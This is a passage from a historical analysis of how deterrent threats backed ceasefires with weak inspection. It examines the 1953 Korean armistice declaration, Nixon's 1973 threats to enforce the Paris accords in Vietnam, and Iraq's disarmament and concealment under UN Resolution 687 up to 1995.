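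Ridgway had a different objection. *The Package Proposal* (Hermes, 1966), a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war, explains that he could not see how his command would deter an attack if the enemy could strengthen its air power at will while his own stayed level or declined. The threat was to bomb, and every MiG on a new North Korean runway would add to the losses of the side doing the bombing. The concession that the threat was supposed to make safe would therefore make the threat less credible. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, had made part of this point on 10 December, when he warned that air attacks on Manchuria would bring heavy losses.

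### Giving up the airfields

The UN side gave up its inspection terms in stages. Late in December 1951 its negotiators offered to drop aerial observation if the Chinese and North Koreans would accept limits on airfields. General Hsieh, who spoke for them on this question, accepted the end of aerial observation but conceded nothing on airfields. He told the Americans, in effect, that withdrawing an unreasonable demand was no concession. Hermes notes that the Chinese and North Koreans did soften their position on another point in January, when they agreed that each army could replace worn-out equipment and rotate its men.

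On 10 January 1952 Washington told Ridgway that his final position would be to drop the restriction on rebuilding airfields if it became the only obstacle to an armistice. He was not to reveal this until then. The warning to China would follow soon after the signing, partly to offset any propaganda the enemy made out of the concession. Ridgway agreed with considerable misgivings. In the "package proposal" of 28 April, the UN side offered to let the North rebuild its airfields. In exchange it asked the other side to accept that prisoners could refuse to go home, and to stop proposing the Soviet Union as one of the neutral countries that would supervise the truce.

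The Americans had thus used their concession on airfields in two bargains. They offered it to their enemies in return for terms on prisoners and neutral supervisors, and they told their allies that they could make it only because of the joint warning. The second bargain caused trouble in May 1953, when Britain suggested that the allies wait until after an armistice to decide whether to issue the warning. Robertson (1953), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, proposed a blunt reply, which American diplomats read to the British embassy on 9 May. The United States regarded the warning as "an important integral part of the armistice arrangements" and had given way on airfields "solely" because every participating government had agreed to join in. If any of them now withdrew, Washington would have to reconsider its terms, and there might be no armistice.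 The Acting Secretary of State also telephoned the British ambassador to warn him of a crisis between the two countries.

"Solely" was an exaggeration, since Bradley had wanted to concede the point partly because he thought the limits unenforceable with or without a threat. But the reply shows that the American government treated the threat as a substitute for terms it had given up. The reply also said that a warning issued on the day of the armistice could not seem provocative, while one that came well afterward might look gratuitous.

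By July the allies had begun to worry that Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, who opposed the armistice, might break it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Deputy Director, Office of Northeast Asian Affairs* (McClurkin, 1953) records a meeting at which the British ambassador pointed out that a breach could come from either side. John Foster Dulles, by then Secretary of State, wanted the governments to sign the statement as soon as possible but thought it might be best not to "brandish" it. He suggested sending it to the UN with the formal report on the armistice, which would take at least a week to prepare. Officials had already renamed the Greater Sanctions Statement the "Joint Policy Declaration", a milder title.

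### What the sixteen governments signed

On 27 July 1953, the day the generals signed the armistice, representatives of sixteen governments signed a joint declaration in Washington. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Colombia, Ethiopia, France, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea was not among them. In the declaration, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library as *Joint Policy Declaration Concerning the Korean Armistice* (1953), they promised to carry out the armistice faithfully and to seek a united and democratic Korea. If there was "a renewal of the armed attack", they would "again be united and prompt to resist". They warned that the consequences of such a breach would be so grave that "in all probability" it would be impossible "to confine hostilities within the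 frontiers of Korea". At France's request, the last sentence said that the armistice must not endanger peace elsewhere in Asia.

The threat had become narrower and vaguer since Bradley first described it to Truman.

| Date | Who | What would trigger it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1951 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | A major violation | Punitive action against China |
| 10 December 1951 | General Bradley | A violation of the armistice | All-out action against China |
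| 20 December 1951 | President Truman's policy paper | Renewed aggression | Military action without geographic limits |
| 27 July 1953 | Sixteen governments | A renewed armed attack | Fighting that would probably spread beyond Korea |

The final declaration covered only a renewed armed attack, the one violation that nobody could hide. It threatened nothing if China shipped in new tanks or turned inspectors away, and it left out the violations that inspectors were supposed to find, so it was barely a standing threat. It also said only that a wider war would probably follow an attack, without committing any government to start one.

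The vagueness hid a disagreement about the punishment. According to Schnabel and Watson, Britain refused in 1951 to support a naval blockade of China. It would accept bombing north of the Yalu River, the border between Korea and China, only after a major attack from beyond the river and if the Americans consulted it first. Dean Acheson, Dulles's predecessor, thought that only bombing and a blockade together would put effective pressure on China. He also conceded that the allies could decide what to do only in the circumstances of the time, a view close to Fechteler's.

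Washington had already shown in private that it was reluctant to widen the war. Hermes reports that when Ridgway's negotiators suggested an ultimatum in March 1952, Washington replied that it would be an empty gesture, because neither the United States nor its allies much wanted to step up the fighting to back it. An invasion would have been a far greater provocation than the deadlock in negotiations that the ultimatum was meant to break, and the sixteen governments had already fought one invasion for three years, so their promise to resist a second was believable. It is much less clear that all sixteen would have joined in attacking China.

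### The ban on new weapons

The armistice allowed each side to rebuild its airfields, but paragraph 13(d) barred both from bringing additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. Each could replace lost or worn-out items "piece-for-piece" with others of the same type and effectiveness. Paragraph 13(c) set similar limits on troops. On 24 December 1951, the Chinese and North Koreans had offered a similarly worded ban on new weapons, as Ridgway reported in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs* (1951), and had argued that it made limits on airfields unnecessary.

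A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check these rules. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's inspection teams watched men and equipment pass through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and the agreement also provided for them to visit the sites of reported violations. The Americans had helped to weaken this system. In March 1952 they feared that Communist inspectors would study secret American equipment, so they accepted the low number of ports in return for an end to detailed inspection. Pilots could also bypass the ports by flying MiGs from Manchuria directly to the rebuilt runways.

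The system soon failed. By early 1955 the UN commander, General John Hull, reported that North Korean officials would not let the teams work effectively and that modern weapons were entering the North in violation of the armistice. South Koreans were also increasingly hostile to the Polish and Czech inspectors stationed among them. Hull wanted to dissolve the commission and cancel the limits on troops and weapons, by unilateral declaration if necessary. In a telegram of 5 February, the Department of the Army (1955) told him that the Defense Department fully supported him but that the State Department thought the step politically and legally undesirable. The United States had negotiated the armistice as an agent of the UN, after consulting fifteen other governments, and would have to consult them again before dropping any provisions.

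The telegram set out several options for the UN side, which could propose abolishing the commission, persuade the Swiss and Swedes to leave it, or confine a couple of teams to the demilitarised zone between the armies. It did not mention war with China or the declaration that sixteen governments had signed eighteen months earlier. Hull was to supply a fully documented case against the other side that Washington could publish, because the allies would need convincing.

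The UN Command cancelled the supervision provisions in 1956 and the ban on rearmament in 1957, according to Jonsson (2006) in the *International Journal of Korean Unification Studies*. Jonsson credits the neutral countries' commission with a significant contribution to peace, even after it had lost most of its work. The neutral countries failed as inspectors, but their continued presence may have been of some use.

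The second cancellation took much longer to settle in Washington. The generals wanted to send two weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, the Honest John rocket and the 280-millimetre cannon. Before the ban ended, the State Department had drafted an instruction allowing newer equipment to replace obsolete types under a liberal reading of 13(d). According to the department's *Disagreement with Defense on Action with Respect to Paragraph 13(d)*, Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, refused to approve the draft unless it included the rocket and the cannon. The department's lawyers said the armistice could not justify either weapon.

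The evidence was also a problem. Officials heard in a National Security Council discussion that the publishable evidence of Communist violations was "rather meager", according to a record held by the National Security Archive. The United States had also told the UN the previous August that it wanted no change to the armistice beyond the one affecting the inspection teams, which made it awkward to produce the evidence now. Dulles warned that the new weapons would cause serious repercussions around the world. Iklé's condition that the public must find the evidence authoritative was far from met, partly because the inspectors had been obstructed.

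The UN Command acted anyway at a meeting of the joint armistice commission on 21 June 1957. Its representative, General Homer Litzenberg, listed alleged violations and announced that his side would no longer consider itself bound by 13(d) until the military balance "has been restored" and the other side had shown it was willing to comply. His North Korean counterpart accused the UN Command of trying to wreck the armistice and turn South Korea into a base for atomic war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting adds that the United States reported the decision to the UN Secretary-General on 9 August.

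At first the United States left the two nuclear-capable weapons out of the equipment it sent. Within days, Lemnitzer (1957) protested in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command* that he had hoped for no restrictions at all. The United States deployed both weapons in South Korea in January 1958.

So the penalty for breaking the weapons ban was that the other side stopped observing it, which was Iklé's "tails we're even". A government that expected nothing worse in 1953 had little reason to keep to the ban. The nuclear weapons may have left the North worse off than a simple return to an arms race would have, but they arrived more than four years after the armistice, and nobody had threatened to send them.

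Radford and the field commanders also wanted modern weapons in Korea for their own reasons, and Hull had asked to cancel the limits more than two years before Litzenberg's speech, so the UN side had no difficulty carrying out the punishment. But the other side would have found it hard to tell whether the Americans were responding to cheating or using it as an excuse for a build-up they already wanted. There is good evidence that the inspectors were obstructed, but it is harder to judge how far the North had rearmed by 1957, because American officials themselves considered the case thin.

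### Why the war did not resume

The ceasefire has held up much better than the weapons ban. Korea has had no general war since 1953, although there have been smaller attacks. North Korean commandos tried to reach the presidential residence in Seoul in 1968, and in 2010 North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, one of the islands that the armistice left under UN control. At most, the declaration deterred an invasion, and several other things could explain why none has happened.

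The presence of American troops is the most obvious other reason the armistice may have held. In November 1951 General Charles Bolte, writing on behalf of Collins, told Ridgway that the only real assurance against renewed fighting was to keep enough military power in and near Korea. Ridgway agreed and wanted to keep about the existing strength for at least another year. Vandenberg's idea of leaving and relying on the threat would have been the best test of whether the threat worked, but it was never tried, and American troops have been in Korea ever since. They can help to defeat an attack, and they make a promise to resist it more believable, because an invader would have to kill Americans on the way to Seoul.

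The declaration was only one item in the American plan. The National Security Council's *United States Tactics Immediately Following an Armistice in Korea* (1953) also called for keeping up UN strength, building up the South Korean army, continuing the trade embargo on China and giving South Korea a security commitment like those to the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The resulting defence treaty came into force in November 1954, so it can't explain why the ceasefire held for the first sixteen months. American officials had expected the declaration to cover that interval. According to McClurkin's memorandum, they had told Rhee this, and Dulles thought Rhee would feel cheated if the governments did not issue it. But the troops were also there during those months, so the effect of the declaration can't be isolated even in this period. The treaty then gave the United States a separate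 commitment to South Korea that did not depend on agreement among sixteen governments.

An attacker would also have faced stronger defences than in 1950. Son (2024), in *The U.S. Decision Making Process and Lessons Learned from the Korean Armistice*, describes how the Chinese and North Koreans dug tunnels and bunkers and laid minefields along the front from mid-1951, and how a UN offensive in October 1952 failed against them. The UN side had fortified its line too. After two years of fighting over the same hills, both sides had little reason to expect much gain from another attack, even without a threat against China.

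Exhaustion probably mattered, though less than one would expect from the casualties. Schnabel and Watson put casualties between July and November 1951 alone at nearly 60,000 for the UN side and almost 234,000 for its enemies. Yet in 1952 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Stalin that China was prepared to fight for another two or three years. He may have been trying to show resolve, since Mao wanted Soviet support for his first five-year plan. Even so, China does not seem to have had to stop fighting. Exhaustion also wears off, so it can hardly explain why the armistice lasted for decades.

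Chinese and Soviet priorities explain the signing better than the other explanations do. Son, who draws on research in Chinese and Soviet documents, argues that both governments deliberately prolonged the war. On 22 April 1952, six days before the UN side offered its package, Mao instructed his negotiators to take a rigid line on prisoners and delay the talks for several months. Stalin argued that if the Americans stayed bogged down in Korea for fifteen or twenty years, they would not start a third world war. He died on 5 March 1953, and within two weeks the new Soviet leaders were calling for a quick end to the fighting. Son concludes that Stalin's death made the armistice possible. The timing supports him, but the death only partly explains why the war never restarted. The timing also suggests that Soviet leaders had lost interest in another Korean war by the time the sixteen governments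 signed their warning. China withdrew its last troops from North Korea in 1958, so it was probably not planning an offensive. If neither ally wanted to fight, the warning had little to deter except an attack by North Korea alone.

To show that the declaration mattered, a historian would need a record of Chinese, Soviet or North Korean leaders considering an attack after July 1953 and rejecting it for fear of a wider war. Son's account contains no such record and does not mention the declaration, but this is only weak evidence that the declaration didn't matter, because the account concentrates on 1951 and 1952, before the governments had signed anything. Stalin's belief in 1952 that the United States was in no position to fight another world war does favour Fechteler, since a man who believed that would probably have discounted a warning of wider hostilities, though his successors may have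 seen it differently.

The declaration most clearly affected the side that issued it. It helped Bradley persuade Truman to accept an armistice with weak inspection, and it gave the State Department something to offer Rhee. Without it, the negotiators might have held out for airfield limits they could not have enforced. The declaration could have been valuable for that reason alone, if it removed one obstacle to ending a war that was killing thousands of people a month. But the long ceasefire does not prove that the threat worked on China.

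Hermes relates in a later chapter that in July 1953 the Chinese and North Koreans were worried about whether Rhee would keep the armistice. Washington had authorised General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor, to sign with or without Rhee's cooperation, but on 8 July it warned him not to imply that the UN Command would use force to make South Korea comply. In their declaration, the sixteen governments promised to observe the armistice themselves and threatened the other side if it attacked, but did not say what they would do if the South attacked first. The Americans had some hold over Rhee, because they planned to arm, rebuild and protect his country on the assumption that he would cooperate in carrying out the armistice, and he could not easily have fought on without their support.

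## Vietnam, 1973: a threat that lost its legal and political backing

Twenty years after the Korean armistice, the United States again left an Asian war under a ceasefire with weak inspection, backed by a threat to resume bombing. It had been fighting for South Vietnam against communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong. All four parties signed the ceasefire in Paris on 27 January 1973. Within sixty days, the United States had to withdraw its last troops and North Vietnam had to release its American prisoners. A little over two years later, North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon.

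### What the Paris agreement banned

The agreement allowed North Vietnam to keep its army in the South. The State Department's *Breakdown of Negotiations, November 1972–December 1972* gives estimates of 140,000 to 300,000 men, and South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, objected mainly to their presence. Article 7 barred new troops, military advisers and arms from entering South Vietnam, but each side could replace old weapons piece for piece through supervised entry points. Article 20 barred the parties from using Laos and Cambodia as bases against one another and required foreign forces to leave both countries. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the South, ran through both.

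Hanoi had a strong reason to break these rules. Most of its troops in the South were positioned along the Laotian or Cambodian border, and only the trail could supply them. In the Department of Defense's *Options to Counter North Vietnamese Infiltration* (1973), a paper sent to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, on 10 March, officials admitted that asking Hanoi to stop supplying those troops was much the same as asking it to remove them. They did not expect Hanoi to agree, whatever the United States did.

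An International Commission of Control and Supervision, made up of Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland, was to monitor the ceasefire. Its protocol, reproduced in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (2001), gave it a headquarters in Saigon, regional teams, and twenty-six local teams in towns across the South. Any party could ask for an investigation, but the commission could report a violation only if all four members agreed, and Hungary and Poland were communist allies of Hanoi. When members disagreed, the commission would forward their separate views, which did not count as a report. Even a unanimous report led only to consultations among the four parties to the agreement, including the violator.

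Washington planned to monitor compliance without relying on the commission. Nixon wanted a "major unilateral U.S. intelligence effort" for this purpose, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*. The group, which was the White House crisis committee chaired by Kissinger, also approved intelligence flights over Laos, Cambodia and South Vietnam, though the agreement would rule out flights over the North. The Americans could therefore detect a violation that the commission would never report.

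### A promise to Saigon and a warning to Hanoi

Nixon used both promises and threats to persuade Thieu to accept the agreement. In a letter of 14 November 1972, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file, he wrote that the commission mattered far less than their own determination to enforce the terms. If Hanoi broke them, he intended "swift and severe retaliatory action". On 17 December, just before American bombers began heavy attacks on Hanoi and Haiphong, he told Thieu that the bombing would also show what he was prepared to do about violations. On 5 January, in *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (Nixon, 1973), he promised that the United States would "respond with full force" if North Vietnam violated the settlement. He also warned of the "gravest consequence" if Thieu rejected the agreement.

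A private promise to an ally does not deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. It also does little to bind the president who makes it, because voters and legislators can't blame him for breaking a promise they never heard about. Congress had not approved these assurances and had no obligation to fund them. Nixon acknowledged the difficulty in the November letter, telling Thieu it was "essential that I have public support" in order to react effectively.

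On 15 March 1973 Nixon publicly indicated that North Vietnam risked renewed bombing if it kept sending men and arms into the South. Two weeks later, hours after the last American prisoners and troops had left, he said on television that its leaders "should have no doubt as to the consequences" if they failed to comply with the agreement. NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon Warns Hanoi* reported that the same speech put a ceiling on the price of beef, pork and lamb. Nixon accused Hanoi of breaking three provisions, on missing Americans, infiltration, and foreign troops in Laos and Cambodia, but he did not say how much more he would tolerate or exactly what he would do. Hanoi could also see that two months of violations had brought no bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

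### Evidence without punishment

American officials saw the violations early. On 6 February, ten days after the signing, a CIA official told the crisis committee that new truck convoys had entered the Ho Chi Minh Trail twice since the ceasefire, though nobody could yet prove that they were going to South Vietnam. The State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* also show that the CIA expected Hanoi to lie low for sixty days while the Americans left. Kissinger asked for contingency plans.

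He then flew to Hanoi and reported to Nixon that its leaders could either largely honour the agreement and seek American aid, or wait for the prisoners to go home and the Americans to withdraw, and then attack. If they chose to attack, he wrote, they "would calculate that we would not have the domestic base or will to respond". The passage appears in the State Department's *Attempting To Implement the Accords, February 1973–December 1973*.

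The Defense Department's paper of 10 March set out three responses.

| Response | Action | Hoped-for effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Warnings to Hanoi, Moscow and Beijing, an extra aircraft carrier, slower clearance of American mines from Northern waters | Show that harsher steps could follow | Virtually committed Washington to act if Hanoi ignored it |
| Attacks on the trail | Two or three days of intense bombing in Laos and Cambodia | Full compliance at best, or a temporary fall in traffic | Threatened the release of the last prisoners |
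| Bombing of the North | A repeat of the December campaign and new mines in the harbours | Damage that Hanoi might find unacceptable | High political risk, and no release of any prisoners still held |

The officials recognised that the prisoners were Hanoi's main leverage. Only three weeks of releases remained, and they calculated that Hanoi could not move enough men and supplies in that time to upset the military balance, so waiting seemed safe. On 13 March the crisis committee concluded that the best military option was to bomb the trails in Laos soon after the third group of prisoners came home, but it left the decision to Nixon. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* for 21 March lists infiltration, bombing, delay, the prisoners and domestic reaction among the subjects he discussed with Kissinger. The same day, the White House counsel, John Dean, warned Nixon that the Watergate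 cover-up was a cancer on the presidency.

By 28 March the evidence was stronger. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee that supply traffic on 24 March had been the heaviest of the year, at an estimated 1,000 tons of rice and 3,000 tons of other goods. About 20,000 men were still on their way south. The CIA had detected no new large units behind them, but its analyst pointed out that Hanoi might not need any more, since these men would restore its forces to the previous year's peak strength. Kissinger ordered that nobody tell the public infiltration was down.

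When Kissinger asked about protesting in public, a State Department official replied, "How are you going to prove it?" According to the State Department minutes, the Americans had given the Canadians their evidence, but the Canadians thought they could not use it because it came from intercepted messages and sensors. The Defense Department had considered publishing a dossier of photographs, transcripts and sensor data, but advised against it at that stage. It feared that Moscow and Beijing would side with Hanoi and that everyone would argue over who had violated what. There were grounds for such an argument, because South Vietnam was also breaking the ceasefire.

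Poor verification therefore made it harder for Nixon to build the public support he needed. But the officials in the room had little doubt that Hanoi was breaking the agreement on a large scale, and their difficulty was deciding to act.

In mid-April the committee again considered how to respond to North Vietnam's violations. In *U.S. Options to Respond to North Vietnam's 1973 Violations*, Heck and Taylor (2019) describe a choice between three to seven days of air strikes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail and another round of talks. Strikes would do real damage to Hanoi's supplies and might show resolve. But they might also lead to more Americans being taken prisoner, only weeks after the last prisoners had come home, and upset the ceasefires being kept or sought in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the B-52 bombers also had metal fatigue. Washington chose talks. In Heck and Taylor's view, Nixon's address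 to the nation about Watergate on 30 April effectively ended the military option.

The United States imposed some smaller penalties. In late April it stopped clearing mines, suspended talks on economic aid and resumed reconnaissance flights over the North. These steps put few Americans at risk and gave Kissinger something to trade, but they did not stop Hanoi's build-up. By the time Kissinger met North Vietnam's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, in May, Hanoi was sending more than 300 tanks and about 300 artillery pieces south. In June Kissinger withdrew the penalties in return for a communiqué meant to put the Paris agreement back into effect, and Nixon congratulated him on getting it when "you had no cards".

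### Congress cuts off the money

Congress was by then trying to stop the bombing of Cambodia, which had continued after the Paris agreement. In June it passed a bill that would have immediately cut off money for combat in Cambodia and Laos. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. With much of the government's funding about to run out, he accepted a compromise that gave him six more weeks but also covered North and South Vietnam. From 15 August 1973, the law barred spending on American combat in, over or off the shores of all four countries. In November Congress overrode another veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which limited the president's power to send forces into combat without congressional approval.

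Nixon could no longer legally carry out his threat unless Congress changed its mind, but the threat did not lose all its effect at once. After meeting Le Duc Tho in December 1973, Kissinger reported that the North Vietnamese took recent American talk of military action seriously "as a 'threat'". A week later he told colleagues that the odds were "60–40 against an offensive" and that he thought Tho was scared. These are the judgments of an American official who had delivered many of the warnings himself, and he also thought the North was militarily weaker than he had believed. But they are some evidence that a threat can keep working for a while after the person who made it has lost the means to carry it out, if the other side suspects that he will find a way.

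Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. His successor, Gerald Ford, had not written the letters to Thieu and was bound by the same law. Congress was also cutting military aid to Saigon. Congress had provided $4.9 billion since fiscal 1973, according to TIME's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam*, but this was not enough to replace every weapon the South used up or lost.

### Hanoi tests the threat

General Van Tien Dung, who commanded North Vietnam's final offensive, writes in his memoir, *Our Great Spring Victory*, that the country's leaders met in October 1974 and discussed whether the Americans would send troops back if Saigon's army faced collapse. They took into account Watergate, Nixon's resignation, the American recession and the fall in aid to Saigon. Le Duan, the head of the party, concluded that the Americans had withdrawn and could hardly jump back in, and that they could not save the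 Saigon government even if they did.

In mid-December Northern forces attacked Phuoc Long, a thinly defended province north of Saigon, and took its capital on 6 January 1975. The party's Politburo was meeting in Hanoi at the time. General Tran Van Tra, a senior commander in the South, recalls in his history of the war that the leadership at first wanted a more limited operation and that he had to argue for permission to go further. In his account, the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, joked that the Americans would not come back even if offered candy. The United States protested the attack but did not respond with bombing.

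Both generals wrote after they had won, and may have remembered being more confident than they were. Their side's plans were more cautious than the joke suggests. The Politburo expected to need two years to win, and it watched how the United States reacted to the loss of one province before risking a general offensive. The attack on the highland town of Ban Me Thuot on 10 March 1975 went so well that Hanoi shortened its timetable, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

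The final offensive was obvious without inspection, so it was the kind of violation a standing threat should deter most easily. Several North Vietnamese divisions were advancing on cities in front of television cameras, and no Polish or Hungarian veto could hide them, but the United States did not bomb. A perfect inspection system would have changed little in 1975, and in 1973 it would mostly have confirmed what the crisis committee already believed. The threat failed because it was no longer credible. Hanoi had come to think, correctly, that punishment was very unlikely.

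The threat lost credibility in two stages. In the spring of 1973, Nixon had the legal power to strike but judged the political consequences too severe and, at first, the risk to the prisoners too high. After August, the law barred him from striking. In April 1975, when Thieu was accusing Washington of breaking its pledge, Ford's press office insisted in a statement, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file, that Nixon's private letters did not differ in substance from his public statements. It added that the 1973 law had "of course" ruled out a military reaction.

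Sixteen countries signed the Korean declaration, and American troops in Korea backed it. In Vietnam, American troops left within sixty days of the agreement, and after that a president who wanted to enforce it would have had to start a new air campaign.

### Did Nixon mean it?

Nixon and Kissinger argued in their memoirs that the threat was real and that Watergate and Congress destroyed it. Internal papers from early 1973 partly support them. Officials planned air strikes in detail in secret meetings, where they had less need to impress Thieu or the public. On 28 March Kissinger told the crisis committee that there were "a hundred ways we could make it look good" while handing Indochina to the communists, but that this was not their purpose. The historian Larry Berman, a critic of both men, argues in *No Peace, No Honor* that they expected Hanoi to break the agreement and planned to respond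 with B-52 strikes for as long as Nixon was in office.

Other historians think Nixon and Kissinger wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and Saigon's fall, long enough for voters not to blame them. Jeffrey Kimball found the phrase in Kissinger's handwriting in the briefing book for his secret trip to Beijing in July 1971. In June 1972 Kissinger told Zhou Enlai that if the United States could live with a communist government in China, it ought to be able to accept one in Indochina, provided it came about over time. Ken Hughes, in *Fatal Politics*, relies heavily on a White House recording of 3 August 1972, in which Nixon says South Vietnam will probably never survive anyway and Kissinger says they need a formula to hold things together for a year or two. Hughes and others also cite the agreement's terms, which left a large Northern army in the South.

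The recording is strong evidence of what the two men expected, but weaker evidence that they had decided to do nothing. A president who thinks an ally will probably lose may still bomb to delay the defeat, particularly if he has promised to and would be embarrassed by an early collapse. The threat may have been sincere for the first year or two and empty afterwards. If so, Kissinger's remarks to Zhou were themselves damaging, because they suggested to one of Hanoi's main backers that the threat would lapse if Hanoi waited. It is unclear how much of this Beijing passed on to Hanoi.

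Nixon's conduct before Congress stopped him is the best test of whether Congress alone disabled the threat, but it is inconclusive. He had six and a half months, aircraft in Thailand and good intelligence, yet he did not attack the Ho Chi Minh Trail to punish infiltration. He also accepted a funding ban wider than the one he had vetoed. Both facts count against the claim. But Hanoi still held American prisoners for two of those months, and after that he had only about a month before his Watergate speech of 30 April.

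Even on the sympathetic reading, Watergate is probably only a partial excuse for the failure to enforce the agreement. American voters had wanted to leave Vietnam for years, and Nixon had told Thieu before Watergate weakened him that he could not enforce the agreement without their support. He could have asked Congress to endorse his promise of enforcement before Thieu accepted the agreement. Congress might well have refused, but then Thieu would have known how far he could rely on the promise.

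## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a threat against a party that could not prove compliance

In 1973 the United States knew that North Vietnam was breaking its agreement and did not strike. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already given up. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had taken the threat of renewed war seriously enough to get rid of his chemical and biological weapons. But he did much of this in secret, and his officials destroyed records that could have shown what had happened to the weapons.

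### The bargain in Resolution 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It had fifteen days to declare what it owned and where. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, and supervise the destruction of what it found. The International Atomic Energy Agency would deal with the nuclear programme. The timetable allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out once the Council had approved it, so the drafters evidently expected the work to take only months.

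The reward for compliance was an end to most sanctions. In August 1990 the Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq, which imported about 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Paragraph 22 of the resolution promised that other countries could buy Iraqi goods again, mostly oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every step of its disarmament. This written assurance was weak because it offered nothing for partial compliance beyond a promise of regular reviews, and because any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, could veto a finding that Iraq had finished.

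The resolution was vaguer about punishment. The ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, which it did on 6 April while calling them unjust. If Iraq later broke them, the Council would take "such further steps as may be required". Pauly, like the American and British governments, reads this to mean that a breach would void the ceasefire and return the parties to a state of war. The text also allows the narrower reading that only the Council could decide to renew the fighting. Iraq's leaders had just lost a war to the governments that held the first view, so they probably didn't need a more explicit threat.

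### Destroying the weapons and the records

Saddam at first intended to cheat. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, recalled that Saddam ordered it to resume soon after the war. Pauly argues that the threat of renewed force then changed his mind. Historians know unusually well what Saddam was thinking because he often recorded meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured many of the tapes in 2003.

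Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, advised Saddam to declare only what the UN already knew about and secretly destroy the rest, which would make the false declaration true. Tariq Aziz, then deputy prime minister, feared that a fuller declaration would give the United States a pretext to attack. A post-invasion CIA review, quoted by Pauly, found that in 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed or dismantled most of the items it had not declared, along with records that could have confirmed their destruction.

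The plan depended on inspectors finding nothing, but they soon found a good deal. By mid-1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. In September Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a building with documents about nuclear weapons work, which led to a standoff in a car park. When inspectors produced evidence of a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat, Iraq admitted to it. At Al-Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on the design of a bomb, an inspection team asked for either better answers about the site's past or the demolition of eight buildings, and Saddam let the team demolish them. Obeidi, who had to hide the purpose of a centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, stripped it to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica that contained no traces of enriched uranium.

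American officials called this behaviour "cheat and retreat". They had good reason to, since a government might behave the same way whether it was protecting an active programme or hiding one that had ended. But by 1993 Obeidi thought that the inspectors had removed Iraq's means of building a bomb and that the deceptions no longer preserved anything.

In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from using its own aircraft, placed anti-aircraft missiles in the southern zone where the coalition had banned Iraqi flights, and sent men across the Kuwaiti border to collect weapons. American, British and French aircraft bombed air-defence sites on 13 January. Four days later American cruise missiles hit a factory near Baghdad that had made equipment for the nuclear programme. Iraq then let the UN flights resume. Iraq had committed these breaches openly, so the coalition could easily prove them. The punishment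 restored the inspectors' access but could not establish whether Iraq's declarations were true.

That November Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and hoped that the Council would lift sanctions at once. France and Russia wanted to ease them step by step, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but he backed down without getting anything in return.

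### Kamel's defection

By early 1995 UNSCOM suspected that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme, and was asking about seventeen tons of biological material. In May Kamel advised Saddam to look for a way to close the question without revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied making any weapons. On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for missiles, a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War, and a secret purchasing network in Europe.

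Within a week Iraqi officials had listed what Kamel knew and which parts Iraq had never declared. They then packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamel owned, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. This allowed Iraq to blame Kamel for hiding everything. In a later review, the CIA judged that this was a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden while saving face, and that Iraq's main efforts at concealment ended in 1995.

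At the time, though, the inspectors had just learned that Iraq had hidden biological weapons from them for four years and confessed only when a defector left it no choice. Each new admission gave them more reason to distrust the next. In November Aziz told Saddam that the other side had proof that Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, and that "we must prove that they have been destroyed". Iraq's records could confirm that it had made the bombs, but it had destroyed many of the records that might have shown what became of them. A party in this position is likely to fail an honest inspection. This raises the false alarm rate, which weakens the threat, as the earlier formula showed.

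### The inspectors leave

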